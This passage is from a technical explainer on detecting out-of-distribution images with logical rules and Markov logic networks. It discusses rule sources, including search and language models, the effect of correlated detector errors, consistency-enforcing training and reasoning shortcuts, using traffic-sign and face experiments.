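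The paper also lists an AUROC of 86.16% for combinations without normalisation and describes this as a substantial drop. The value is the same for the ensemble and ViM, and it equals the MLN's own result to two decimal places. The detector's score evidently did not affect the ranking in that test, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a program multiplies unnormalised scores.

For each new image, a program could calculate the share of validation images with an equal or higher score, which avoids choosing a curve. With 4,209 validation signs, this method can distinguish probabilities down to about 0.02%. All images scoring above the highest validation score would get zero, but adding a small constant to every count would let the program use the rules to distinguish between them.

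### Running time

Kirchheim and Ortmeier wrote a compiler that turns each rule from readable text into operations that a graphics processor can apply to many images at once. This keeps the overhead at the few milliseconds per batch mentioned earlier, and leaving out the normalising sum reduces it further. A program could keep that saving and still produce probabilities by computing the sum once and storing it, because the sum doesn't change after training.

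Computing the sum slows training because it must be recomputed every time the weights change. The sum has 1,720 terms for traffic signs and 16,384 for the 14 face attributes. The five face rules involve only six of those attributes. The other eight only multiply the sum by a constant, so 64 terms would be enough.

Rules that linked all 40 CelebA attributes could require a sum over 1.1 trillion states. For large MLNs, Kirchheim and Ortmeier suggest the pseudo-likelihood, which Richardson and Domingos use to learn weights from databases. It replaces the probability of the whole state with the product of each attribute's probability given all the others. A program can find the probability that a person is young, given the other 39 attributes, by comparing only two states, and the normalising sum cancels out. Computing the pseudo-likelihood for one face therefore takes 40 such comparisons.

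## Where the rules come from

A Markov logic network can learn how far to trust a rule, but something has to supply the rule first. Regulations supplied the traffic-sign rules, WordNet supplied the primate hierarchy, and a search program supplied the rules for faces. Language models are another possible source. The options differ in the work they save and in the mistakes they tend to introduce:

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
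|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations and experts | a person writes and maintains every rule | complete in regulated domains, patchy elsewhere | overlooked exceptions, such as green bananas |
| Existing taxonomies | very little, if the classes match the entries | which category contains which, but not appearance | entries that mix kinds with parts or confuse meanings |
| Search over data | attribute labels, computing time and sometimes example outliers | any pattern among the chosen attributes | accidental patterns |
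| Language models | a description or sample images, and a person to check the result | potentially any domain people have written about | missing, wrong or unobservable conditions |

### Regulations and experts

An engineer can write the 43 traffic-sign rules in an afternoon without seeing any outliers, but has to update them when the training data changes. For example, Japanese stop signs are red triangles, so the German rules reject them. That is correct for a classifier trained on German signs, but it becomes a false alarm if someone adds Japanese photographs to the training set without updating the rules.

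Detection on traffic signs improves as rules are added, reaching an AUROC of 86.2% with all 43. Each rule adds 0.84 points on average, equivalent to about 1.7% of the outliers, but the contributions vary widely, as the large gain from the stop-sign rule showed. A rule for a sign that the class network rarely predicts for outliers adds almost nothing, even if the rule is true. Engineers usually cannot tell in advance which rules will add little, so they need to write all of them.

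Expert knowledge can also prevent false alarms on unusual cases. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (2026) deals with recorded sequences of steps in a business process. A neural network trained on such records tends to reconstruct rare sequences badly and therefore treat them as anomalies. Adding rules about the process is meant to help the network reconstruct rare sequences that follow those rules.

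### Taxonomies

A program can convert a taxonomy into subclass rules, as with WordNet and the primates, but it also copies the taxonomy's quirks. Ascárate and colleagues built rules from the class hierarchy of Open Images, a large collection of annotated photographs. In that hierarchy, a tank is both a building and a vehicle, and a seat belt comes under "land vehicle", although it is part of a vehicle, not a kind of vehicle.

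Incomplete labels cause a different problem. An annotator may label a Labrador in a photograph without labeling it a dog. A "dog" network trained on such labels learns to output "no" for Labradors, so the outputs for ordinary photographs break the rule that Labradors are dogs. Ascárate and colleagues avoid this by adding all the broader labels before training.

Once they have done so, no labelled image can break a subclass rule. This is ideal for a strict check, because only a detector's mistake can then cause a false alarm. But Ascárate and colleagues needed test images that break the rules, so they reversed some rules, producing "tableware implies bottle" and "land vehicle implies bicycle and car". A photograph of a single car breaks the second of these. Their network detected violations of that rule with an AUROC of 98.9%, so a network can be good at detecting that a rule is broken even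 when the rule is not worth enforcing.

### The greedy search

CelebA has neither regulations nor a taxonomy, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier wrote a program to search for rules. It represents each candidate rule as a small tree whose leaves are attributes, possibly negated, and whose branching points are logical connectives. The stop-sign rule has three levels, with the implication arrow at the top, the class and the "and" below it, and the colour and shape at the bottom. For faces, the program allowed at most two levels and only the arrow as a connective, so each candidate is either a single attribute or an implication between two.

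This gave 702 candidates. The number fits a count based on 13 attributes, each either negated or not, which gives 26 single-attribute rules and 26 × 26 = 676 implications. The paper mentions 14 attributes, which would give 812 candidates, so the program may have left one out. Under this count, many candidates are redundant. For example, "lipstick implies no beard" and "beard implies no lipstick" are logically equivalent.

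The aim is to find the set of rules $\varphi$ with the highest value of

$$\text{AUROC}(\varphi) - \lambda\,|\varphi|$$

where $|\varphi|$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each one. Trying every possible set would mean training and testing more than $10^{211}$ detectors. The program takes a greedy approach instead, which needs only 702:

1. Start with an empty set of rules and a baseline AUROC.
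2. Add the next candidate provisionally and fit the weights on the training faces.
3. Measure the AUROC on a validation set of faces and outliers. The outliers here were close-up photographs of textures.
4. Keep the candidate if the AUROC has risen by more than one percentage point. Otherwise, discard it and go on to the next.

The program keeps a candidate rule only if it raises the AUROC by more than one percentage point. If the AUROC is 80%, the program discards a candidate that raises it to 80.7% but keeps one that raises it to 81.4%, and the next candidate must then exceed 82.4%. The program tests each candidate only once, so the result can depend on the order. If two rules are useful only together, it may discard the first before testing the second. Kirchheim and Ortmeier acknowledge that the search does not guarantee the best set of rules.

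The one-point minimum would not work for traffic signs. The average hand-written rule adds 0.84 points to the rules-only detector, so the search would discard many of them. No rule could pass when added to the ensemble, because its AUROC is already 99.8% and can rise by only 0.2 points. Yet the 43 rules together removed more than a third of the ensemble's false alarms. A search with this threshold finds a few strong patterns but cannot build a large knowledge base from rules that each add little.

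### What the five rules mean

The program kept five rules for faces:

| Rule | Is it true of the faces? |
|---|---|
| Everyone is young. | No, 22.6% lack the label "young". |
| Everyone who wears heavy make-up has grey hair. | No, it is false for most of them. |
| Everyone who wears lipstick has grey hair. | No, it is false for at least 91% of them. |
| Nobody who wears lipstick has a beard. | Yes, with rare exceptions. |
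| Nobody who isn't male has a beard. | Yes, with rare exceptions. |

A person describing faces might write the two rules about beards but would not suggest the other three. The program kept those three because they helped separate celebrity photographs from textures. A texture has no age, but the "young" network still outputs "yes" or "no" for it. The rule "everyone is young" would by itself score a point above chance if the network output "no" for roughly 25% of the textures, compared with 22.6% of the faces.

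The grey-hair rules are stranger, but the way the weights are set explains their form. Nearly everyone who wears lipstick breaks the lipstick rule, so it mostly records whether the lipstick network detected lipstick. The simpler rule "everyone wears lipstick" has no influence on the score, although it would seem to record the same thing. The weights come from faces alone, and 47% of the faces have lipstick. A rule that is true about half the time gets a weight close to zero (here −0.1). Because grey hair is rare, linking lipstick to it gives a rule that the faces break much more often than random states would, so its weight is far enough below zero to affect the score.

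These rules are readable but misleading without their weights, so an explanation shown to a user would need to include the sign of each weight.

### Too many rules and the wrong outliers

Without the one-point minimum, the program kept 40 rules and overfitted, so some of the gains on the validation images did not carry over to new ones. This is expected when a program tries 702 candidates and accepts any improvement, however small, because some candidates will help by chance. Raising the minimum reduced the number of rules and the overfitting, but raising it too far lowered performance because the program began to discard useful rules.

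Adding more rules helped on traffic signs but not always on faces. The sign rules are true regardless of which outliers are collected, so one that doesn't help usually does little harm. The only evidence for a rule found by search is its validation result.

The result also depends on which outliers the search uses. Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the search with each of their outlier collections and tested the resulting rules, combined with the Mahalanobis method, on the remaining collections. The rules from most searches still improved on the Mahalanobis method alone. The exception was the search with Gaussian noise, images in which every pixel has a random value. They conclude that the outliers used in a search should be diverse and realistic.

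A likely reason for the failure is that a neural network gives much the same output for all noise images. If the networks label nearly every one of them as, say, an older man without a beard, the program needs only rules that single out this combination of labels. Such rules have no particular connection with photographs of landscapes or plants.

Because the search needs example outliers, it can also be compared with using those outliers to train an extra yes/no detector, which had a larger effect on faces than the rules did. But the search has the advantage of producing rules that a person can read.

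### Searching without outliers

Ascárate and colleagues find rules from ordinary data alone. Their program takes every pair of concepts A and B and calculates how often B is present when A is:

$$\hat{P}(B \mid A) = \frac{\#(A \wedge B)}{\#(A)}$$

If the result is at least 99.5%, the program adds the rule "A implies B". If it is at most 0.5%, the program adds "A implies not B". It ignores any A that appears in fewer than 5% of the examples, and it keeps at most 25 rules.

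These default settings would lead to very different rules for CelebA. At most 8.9% of the people with lipstick have grey hair, so "lipstick implies grey hair" could not qualify. The rules about beards probably would, but "grey hair implies not young" would not, because only 4.2% of the faces have grey hair. A minimum frequency prevents the program from drawing conclusions from a handful of examples, but it also removes rules about uncommon attributes, which may be especially informative about outliers.

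Mined rules can still be poor if the thresholds are loose. For computer-generated videos of colliding objects, Ascárate and colleagues also included mined rules with several conditions. One is that if a sphere and a cube collide, they do so in the first half of the video and after entering the scene. Of the 2,056 videos with such a collision, 1,015 break this rule. The rule was usable for testing whether a network recognises violations, but enforcing it strictly would reject almost half of these ordinary videos.

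### Rules about people

Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn that their search can build discrimination against under-represented groups into a system. Their example is the rule that only men have beards, which raises the outlier scores of women with beards. Ascárate and colleagues similarly warn that mined rules can inflate the anomaly scores of legitimate cases that are rare in the data.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn about such biases but argue that a Markov logic network makes them easier to find and correct, because its rules are visible, while a neural network's biases are hidden in its weights. A person can lower the weight of an objectionable rule by hand, and the fitted weights allow for exceptions if the training data contain enough of them.

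The argument about visible rules is convincing for five rules, but less so for 40 rules with positive and negative weights. Editing the rules also has limits, because removing the beard rule does not change how the Mahalanobis method scores a bearded woman, and the combined detector still uses that score.

The argument about fitted weights is weaker, because it depends on the group being well represented, while the concern is about groups that are not. For a rule fitted by itself until the optimiser converges, the weight grows as the exceptions become rarer:

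| Share of faces that break the rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 5.8 |
| 0.01% | 8.1 |

The smaller the group, the more likely the detector is to flag its members as OOD. If OOD means "improbable under the training distribution", then a detector that flags rare people is applying the definition correctly. Correcting the bias means deciding to accept some improbable inputs anyway, and that decision can't be learned from the same photographs.

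The warning should also cover the rule "everyone is young". If this rule has a positive weight, as the label counts suggest, it raises the outlier scores of more than a fifth of the celebrities. Older people are a much larger group than bearded women, and the rule is just as easy to see.

### Translating descriptions with language models

Language models could reduce the work of writing rules by translating a person's description into logic or by supplying the knowledge themselves. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the first approach in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*. They gave open-weight models a list of attributes and a description of how these depend on one another, and asked for logical formulas in one of five notations. If a formula contained a syntax error, the model received the error message and could correct it.

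The 18 tasks extend the collection in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which includes expert-written rules, such as one requiring a car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Two formulas can look different and mean the same thing, so Bortolotti and colleagues compared the states allowed by the generated and reference formulas. Precision is the share of states allowed by the generated formula that the reference also allows, and recall is the share of the reference's allowed states that the generated formula also allows. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

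For example, the knowledge base with three signs (stop, priority road and keep right) has 27 states, three of which are valid. If a model omits the rule for keep-right signs, all nine colour and shape combinations are valid for that sign, which makes 11 valid states in total. Precision is then 3/11, recall is 100%, and F1 is 0.43. If the model includes the rule but writes "yellow" instead of "blue", precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67.

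The wrong colour lowers F1 less than the omission does, but it is much worse for a strict check because it makes the system reject every correctly described keep-right sign. The omission only lets some outliers pass. Recall is therefore the first measure to check when choosing a model to write rules for this purpose. Bortolotti and colleagues also stress recall, because their predictors can never output a state that the formula excludes.

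These are results for some of the models, averaged over notations and prompts, with detailed descriptions:

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Formulas with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.838 | 7.8% |
| gemma4-31b | 0.706 | 0.732 | 0.782 | 3.9% |
| qwen3-32b | 0.655 | 0.678 | 0.712 | 14.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 0.372 | 0.402 | 0.423 | 30.6% |
| gemma3-27b | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.164 | 55.6% |

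Notation also mattered. The models' average F1 was 0.575 when they wrote Python code with the constraint library CPMpy, and 0.364 when they wrote directly in the numerical format that logic solvers use. With CPMpy, a detailed description and a request to reason step by step, gpt-oss-120b produced exactly the reference set of valid states on 16 of the 18 tasks. A medium-sized model, olmo3-32b-think, did so on 11 and qwen3-8b on 10. Most of their other attempts produced no usable formula, which is easy to notice, but one formula from qwen3-8b was usable and allowed only 2% of the valid states.

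Bortolotti and colleagues then built the formulas into classifiers that must obey them. Where the formulas were usable, the classifiers did nearly as well as with the reference rules, with an average difference in F1 of less than 0.03. Even a formula that allowed 75% too many states did little harm, probably because the classifier learned from its training data to avoid the extra ones. An OOD check can't compensate in this way, so an outlier can have any of the extra combinations without breaking a rule.

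The results are encouraging about language models' ability to translate descriptions into rules, but they don't show that the models know the domain. Average F1 fell from 0.455 to 0.330 when the descriptions were less detailed. For traffic signs, a sufficiently detailed description would list every sign's colour and shape, and a person who has that list hardly needs a language model to turn it into rules.

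### Letting a model supply the knowledge

*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses models to propose both the attributes and the rules. A vision-language model first lists what appears in a sample of training images from each class. GPT-4o-mini uses these observations and the class name to suggest further attributes, and joins up to three of them into a rule. It then rates how plausible each rule is, and the program keeps those that score above 0.7.

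The training images matter because a model given only the class name often generates concepts that no image can show. For basophils, a type of white blood cell, an earlier system generated "presence of allergic response". For satellite photographs of dense housing, it generated high demand for housing. A concept detector can't use either of these, even though they are related to the class.

To classify a new image, a vision-language model estimates how clearly each attribute is present, and the program combines the best-matching rule with the model's direct answer. On one set of satellite photographs, accuracy was 41.3% without rules, 48.0% with rules based on class names and 57.3% with rules based on images. On blood cells, the same model with image-based rules reached only 18.1%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight types. Sinha and colleagues did not compare the rules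 with a reference set, so these gains are only indirect evidence that the rules are correct.

Their rules also run from features to class, which is the wrong direction for an OOD check. "Rows of crops and green areas imply farmland" helps to recognise farmland, but a sofa has no rows of crops, so it satisfies the rule whatever label the classifier gives it. The check needs rules that run from a class to the features that must be present.

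The closest use of model-written rules for detecting outliers seems to be in inventory monitoring. *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (Zhang and Jain, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find products with unusual weekly inventory figures. Several vision-language models label graphs of past figures as normal or anomalous, and human experts review samples of the labels. A language model then writes rules with numerical thresholds and revises them over several rounds, using reports on whether they raise too many or too few alarms.

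On 10,000 products, the rules had an F1 of 92.0% and took 4.27 seconds. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 about each product directly gave 96.0% but took about five hours. The same kind of models labelled both the training and test data, with human review each time, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models. These rules describe known kinds of anomaly, such as a value of at least 80, whereas the traffic-sign rules describe normal signs and can catch outliers nobody anticipated.

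As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test that applies rules written by a language model to the outputs of an image classifier's concept detectors. CelebA would be a good dataset for such a test. A language model could write rules for the 14 attributes, and the existing procedure could fit the rules' weights on ordinary faces. Unlike the greedy search, this would need no example outliers, so comparing the two methods on the same test images would show how much the search gains from using them.

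## Correlated errors and consistency that is trained in

Even a correct rule catches an outlier only if the detectors' outputs violate it. If the class, colour and shape networks agree that a sofa is a red, octagonal stop sign, the sofa passes every check. The method therefore depends on the detectors making inconsistent mistakes on OOD images, which no rule can guarantee.

### Two detectors that err separately or together

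Suppose there are three kinds of sign, stop (red), priority road (yellow) and keep right (blue), and two detectors, one for class and one for colour. On outliers, each detector returns each of its three values a third of the time. If the two outputs are independent, the colour matches the class by chance on a third of the outliers, and the outputs break a rule on the other two thirds.

Suppose both detectors respond to the same patch of colour, so any bluish image gets the outputs "keep right" and "blue". The predicted colour then always matches the predicted class, so no outlier breaks a rule. An engineer testing each detector separately would notice no difference, because each still returns every value a third of the time.

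Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. If the colour output follows the class output on a share $c$ of outliers and is independent on the rest, then

$$P(\text{invalid}) = (1 - c)\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}$$

At $c = 0.5$, the rules catch 33% of the outliers.

Correlated errors also reduce rule violations on ordinary signs. If each detector is wrong on 2% of these signs and the errors are independent, at least one detector is wrong on 3.96% and both are wrong on 0.04%. Nearly all signs with an error therefore get one right value and one wrong value, which breaks a rule. If the detectors always fail on the same signs and in matching ways, no ordinary sign breaks a rule. For detectors of a given accuracy, matching errors reduce both the number of outliers caught and the number of false alarms.

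### One encoder for three concepts

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested what happens when the traffic-sign detectors share most of their network. A single encoder, a WideResNet-40, turns the image into features, and a separate linear layer for each concept computes logits from them. If an outlier's features resemble those of a stop sign, all three layers receive the same misleading input. During training, such features always came with the labels "stop sign", "red" and "octagon", so the layers are likely to return that valid combination.

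These are the results with separate and shared encoders, in percent:

| Detector | AUROC, separate | AUROC, shared | FPR95, separate | FPR95, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 99.80 | 99.14 | 0.86 | 3.28 |
| Strict check | 86.17 | 47.69 | 93.76 | 100.00 |
| LogicOOD | 99.85 | 56.96 | 0.48 | 60.01 |
| MLN | 86.16 | 53.61 | 93.76 | 100.00 |
| MLN plus ensemble | 99.89 | 98.88 | 0.54 | 3.67 |

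The strict check became slightly worse than guessing, and adding it to the ensemble, which worked well alone, made detection much worse. Kirchheim and Ortmeier had expected a drop because they thought a shared encoder would correlate the detectors' errors. As they point out, the MLN still outperforms the strict check, but the ensemble with the MLN is slightly worse than the ensemble alone, so anyone using this shared encoder would do better without the rules.

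The MLN combination lost so little because the ensemble's survival probability can outweigh a broken rule. An ordinary sign that breaks a rule can still rank below an outlier that satisfies every rule if the ensemble scores the sign as normal and the outlier as very unusual. LogicOOD ranks the sign above the outlier because it puts every invalid state at the top.

### Do correlated errors explain the drop?

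If the errors were as correlated as possible, the outputs would always match and no image would break a rule. The strict check would then have an AUROC of 50%, close to the measured 47.69%, but LogicOOD would be identical to the ensemble, with an AUROC of 99.14% instead of the measured 56.96%. LogicOOD can fall that far below the ensemble only if the rules reject a large share of ordinary signs.

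The table allows an estimate of that share. Let $t$ be the share of outliers that break a rule and $f$ the share of ordinary signs that do. The strict check's AUROC implies that $t - f$ is −4.6 percentage points. As in the primate experiment, the rejected ordinary images lower LogicOOD's AUROC by $f(1 - t/2)$ compared with a perfect ranking. LogicOOD's AUROC is 43.0 points below 100% and 42.2 points below the ensemble's, so this loss is between 42.2 and 43.0 points. The rules therefore rejected between 57% and 59% of ordinary signs and caught between 53% and 55% of outliers.

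| | If no image breaks a rule | If 59% of ordinary signs and 54% of outliers do | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict check, AUROC | 50% | 48% | 47.69% |
| LogicOOD, AUROC | 99% | 57% | 56.96% |
| LogicOOD, FPR95 | 3% | about 60% | 60.01% |

Kirchheim and Ortmeier do not report these shares, which are inferred from averages over several training runs on the assumption that the runs were similar. The FPR95 was not used in the calculation, but it is consistent with the result. To catch 95% of outliers, LogicOOD has to flag all the ordinary signs with invalid states plus a few others, or about 60% of ordinary signs.

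With separate networks, the MLN's AUROC was practically the same as the strict check's, because so few ordinary signs broke a rule. With the shared encoder, it is 5.9 points higher than the strict check's, and a gap that large is possible only if many ordinary signs break rules.

With separate encoders, the rules caught about 72% of outliers and rejected at most 0.23% of ordinary signs. Correlated errors could explain why the share of outliers caught fell to about 54%, but not why the share of ordinary signs rejected rose to almost 60%. Each ordinary sign with an invalid state has at least one wrong output, so the error rates of the three detectors must add up to at least 57%, and the worst detector must have been wrong on at least 19% of signs. Less accurate detectors explain most of the drop better than correlated errors do.

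That explanation also has a problem. Detectors that are often wrong usually have low confidence too, yet the ensemble, which uses only confidence, still separated signs from outliers with an AUROC of 99.14%. A programming error could produce this pattern. For example, if a layer's third output stands for "blue" but the checking program treats it as "yellow", many ordinary signs will break rules even though the layer is as confident as before. The published figures are consistent with both such an error and a real loss of accuracy. The code is public, so someone could rerun the experiment and measure each layer's accuracy on ordinary signs.

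A proper test of correlated errors would compare shared and separate detectors of equal accuracy and count the outliers whose outputs break a rule with each. Until someone does this, the case for separate networks rests mainly on the original suspicion of Kirchheim and colleagues. That suspicion is plausible, but separate networks do not guarantee independent errors. The three sign networks have the same architecture, pre-training and training photographs, and their colour and shape labels follow from the class.

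### Checking consistency and enforcing it

A shared encoder may make outputs agree unintentionally. Other methods enforce agreement deliberately, because a contradictory output is a defect in most applications. These methods change the outputs, or the network that produces them, to satisfy the rules, whereas an OOD check only compares the outputs with the rules.

Semantic loss, the milder form of enforcement, adds the penalty described earlier, $-\log P(\mathcal{S} \mid x)$, to the ordinary training loss with weight $\lambda$. After training, the network returns its most probable output without correction, so it can still break a rule.

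A semantic probabilistic layer makes this impossible. Bortolotti and colleagues describe it as a final layer that multiplies the network's probability for each state, $q(z \mid x)$, by a factor $c(z)$ that is zero for invalid states, and then rescales the result:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{q(z \mid x)\,c(z)}{Z_x}, \qquad Z_x = \sum_z q(z \mid x)\,c(z)$$

The system returns the most probable state under $p$, which is always valid. If $c(z) = 1$ for every valid state, this is the semantic conditioning described earlier, and $Z_x$ is the probability mass on valid states.

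Lazzari and colleagues compared both methods with a plain network, using circuits that they had compiled from an ontology. They generated an ontology with 10 mutually exclusive categories and 5 relations, and then created noisy numerical descriptions of pairs of objects. The network had to name the category of each object and the relations between them. The four datasets differ in the kind of noise, and each network had 1,000 training samples and 500 test samples. In the table, the first number is the percentage of outputs that were correct in every detail, and the second is the percentage that satisfied the ontology. The semantic loss has a strength of $\lambda = 0.01$:

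| Dataset | Plain network | Semantic loss | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 / 29.1 | 13.2 / 99.3 | 21.9 / 100 |
| 2 | 30.6 / 30.7 | 30.6 / 98.5 | 50.0 / 100 |
| 3 | 6.1 / 0.7 | 6.3 / 100 | 25.6 / 100 |
| 4 | 16.4 / 13.3 | 14.8 / 99.8 | 29.1 / 100 |

Even on the best dataset, the plain network satisfied the ontology on less than a third of samples. Semantic loss raised this to almost 100% but left the share of correct outputs nearly unchanged, so the network learned to make mistakes that satisfy the rules. The layer improved accuracy, but at least half of its outputs were still wrong, and all of them were consistent. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, was consistent on at least 99.8% of samples but completely correct on only 2% to 5%.

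The second dataset shows how much information this can remove. With the plain network, a strict consistency check would have rejected 69% of the samples, and nearly all the answers it accepted would have been correct. After training with semantic loss, the same check would have accepted 98.5%, and only 31% of the accepted answers would have been correct.

On the third and fourth datasets, the plain network's share of correct outputs is higher than its share of consistent ones. This should be impossible because the true labels satisfy the ontology, so these figures warrant caution. If consistency was calculated differently from correctness, the comparison for the second dataset may also be less reliable.

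Semantic loss might still help an OOD check. A check that rejects 69% of ordinary samples is useless as an outlier detector, and semantic loss would reduce that rate to 1.5%. The penalty applies only to training images, so outliers might continue to produce contradictions. But if the network learns to return valid combinations for any input, outliers might stop producing contradictions. Lazzari and colleagues tested only samples from the training distribution, so their results do not show which would happen.

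Another of their experiments suggests that semantic loss improves consistency only when it can adjust both sides of a rule. When they supplied the correct categories and the network predicted only the relations, the plain network was consistent on 77.1% of the first dataset, and semantic loss changed this by less than half a percentage point. An OOD check might therefore keep its warning signal if at least one detector is trained separately from the rest.

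### The signal that remains before enforcement

After full enforcement, a contradiction can no longer be detected from the final output. Suppose the three-sign example also has a shape network, and the input is a blue stop sign. The networks assign a probability of 0.98 each to "stop sign", "blue" and "octagon", and 0.01 to every other value. The mass on valid states, $Z_x$, is about 0.0097, and nearly all of it falls on the red, octagonal stop sign. Dividing by $Z_x$ gives that state a probability of 99%. A real stop sign, with 0.98 for "red", gets almost the same final probability, practically 100%, but its $Z_x$ is much higher, at 0.94.

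A system can therefore enforce the rules and still detect the contradiction if it saves $Z_x$ or the original predicted state before the layer changes anything. This takes no extra computation, since the layer has to calculate $Z_x$ anyway. However, $Z_x$ seems to be untested as an outlier score.

The signal also depends on how the networks were trained. If engineers train each detector on its own labels and add the layer afterwards, a low $Z_x$ means the detectors disagree or are unsure. If the layer is present during training, $Z_x$ can lose this meaning, because the loss depends only on the rescaled probabilities. Suppose the colour and shape networks for the 43 traffic signs learn nothing and give all 40 combinations the same probability. The layer then fills in the predicted class's colour and shape, and the loss can still fall to zero. $Z_x$ is 1/40 for every image, including those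 that don't show a traffic sign.

Some versions of the layer provide no such signal. In the version Lazzari and colleagues used, the network sets the weights inside a circuit that contains only valid states, rather than producing probabilities for all states. Invalid states therefore never receive any probability to measure, and a consistency check alongside such a layer needs separate detectors.

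### Reasoning shortcuts

Training through rules can also change what the concepts mean. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data record only whether the car should stop, so the network has to work out the two concepts itself. It can learn to output "red light" whenever it detects a red light or a pedestrian. All its decisions to stop or go are then correct, even though its "red light" concept also covers pedestrians.

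This error, called a reasoning shortcut, becomes dangerous when the rules change. If a new rule allows the car to proceed in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians, the car may drive towards a pedestrian whom the network has misclassified as a red light.

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define a shortcut as a function $\alpha$ that changes at least some concept values but leaves the final label the same:

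$$\varphi(\alpha(c)) = \varphi(c)$$

Here $c$ is the list of true concept values, $\varphi$ is the rule that computes the label from them, and the equation has to hold for all combinations that occur in the data. In one of their test problems, a network is shown pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learns only from the sums. The training pairs are 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets every sum right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2 also gets every sum right. No amount of training on these pairs can distinguish these two readings from the correct one.

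The mistake appears on new combinations. Under the first of the two wrong readings, the program reads a pair of threes as twos and computes 4 instead of 6. The rule for addition cannot detect this, because 4 is the correct sum of the misread digits. Here too, the check needs an estimate that does not depend on the digit readings. A second network that estimates the sum directly from the image might output 6 and expose the error.

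Extra rules can prevent some shortcuts during training. Song and Hoehndorf add soft rules, which work like the weighted rules in an MLN. Breaking a rule of weight $\lambda$ multiplies a state's probability by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, where $\beta$ sets the overall strength. For example, the rule that red and green lights are never on together penalizes the network that reports pedestrians as red lights, because the network breaks the rule whenever a pedestrian appears next to a green light. A rule helps only if it distinguishes the intended meaning from the shortcut. The sum of two digits is the same in either order, so rules that treat both digits alike cannot stop a network from swapping them.

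Soft rules also tolerate mistakes better than hard ones. Suppose someone writes a rule that wrongly says keep-right signs are yellow. If the rule is hard, the correct state for every keep-right sign has a probability of zero whatever the network outputs, and training on those images can't raise it. If the rule is soft, with weight 2 and $\beta = 1$, the correct state keeps 13.5% of its original weight, so the network can still learn it. Song and Hoehndorf prove that a single wrong hard rule can cause this collapse, while the effect of a wrong soft rule is bounded. Soft rules also help an OOD check because the network can still output an invalid state.

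Marconato and colleagues describe reasoning shortcuts as a problem of concepts without direct labels, so the traffic-sign and face detectors are less exposed to them, because each detector learns from labels for its own concept. A colour network that recognises the class instead of the colour has a different fault, since it is right on every ordinary sign and its outputs match the training labels. Neither fault can be detected from accuracy on ordinary images, but both can prevent a contradiction from appearing on an unusual one. Testing for them requires images that break the usual pairing of concepts, such as a blue stop sign or a pedestrian at a green light.

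## Which outliers the check catches and which it misses

The rule check can catch an outlier only if that outlier leads the networks to an invalid state. The table lists when this happens for the main kinds of unusual input to a traffic-sign system:

| Input | True attributes | The check rejects it if |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image, such as a sofa | no known class fits | the networks' answers clash |
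| Forbidden combination, such as a blue stop sign | they break a rule | the networks report the combination correctly |
| New class that looks like a known one, such as an unfamiliar red, circular sign | no known class fits, but the colour and shape are permitted | the class network picks a sign with a different appearance |
| Known class in unusual conditions, such as a snow-covered stop sign | they satisfy every rule | a network misreads the sign |
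| Known class after an attacker has altered the image | they satisfy every rule | the attacker fools some networks but not others |

### Four images from the traffic-sign experiment

Kirchheim and colleagues illustrate their method with three outliers and one ordinary sign. The table gives the outputs of all four networks, including the sign detector that LogicOOD+ adds:

| Image | Class and confidence | Colour and shape | Sign detector | Result |
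|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier 1 | priority road, 100% | red square | no sign | rejected |
| Ordinary sign, partly hidden | keep right, 96.35% | yellow square | sign | rejected |
| Outlier 2 | priority road, 100% | yellow square | no sign | rejected |
| Outlier 3 | keep left, 96.37% | blue circle | sign | accepted |

The classifier is least confident about the ordinary sign, so MSP would rank it as the most likely outlier of the four images.

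For outlier 1, the colour rule makes a difference only in the basic LogicOOD. In LogicOOD+, the sign detector rejects the image anyway.

The benchmark counts rejecting the partly hidden sign as a false alarm, although the rejection prevents the car from acting on a wrong label. A snow-covered stop sign may count as OOD under the density definition, but its true state satisfies the knowledge base, so the check accepts it when all the networks classify it correctly. That definition counts the acceptance as a miss, even though the correct classification is good for the driver.

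Outlier 2 breaks only the rule that every image must show a sign. Training the network that detected it required auxiliary outliers.

Outlier 3 satisfies every rule and produces the same state as a real keep-left sign. To distinguish them, engineers would need another concept, such as the arrow's direction, or a score that uses information from the image beyond its state.

Kirchheim and colleagues chose these images to show different outcomes, so the three rejections out of four are not evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

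### What a broken rule explains

An ordinary detector might give outlier 1 a score of −0.62, which a person can only compare with the threshold. The broken rule shows that the class label implies yellow but the colour network predicted red. Someone looking at the image can quickly see which network is wrong, or that the image doesn't show a sign at all.

Engineers can also count how many inputs each rule rejects. If most false alarms break the rule for one type of sign, that rule may contain a mistake, or one of the networks may perform poorly on that sign. A list of outlier scores doesn't help engineers narrow down the cause in this way.

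Another advantage, according to Kirchheim and colleagues, is that a safety assessor can read the rules and judge whether they are complete. Nobody can currently do this with a network's weights. Even complete rules can miss outliers, though. In the traffic-sign experiment, every class had a rule, but about 28% of the outliers still satisfied all the rules.

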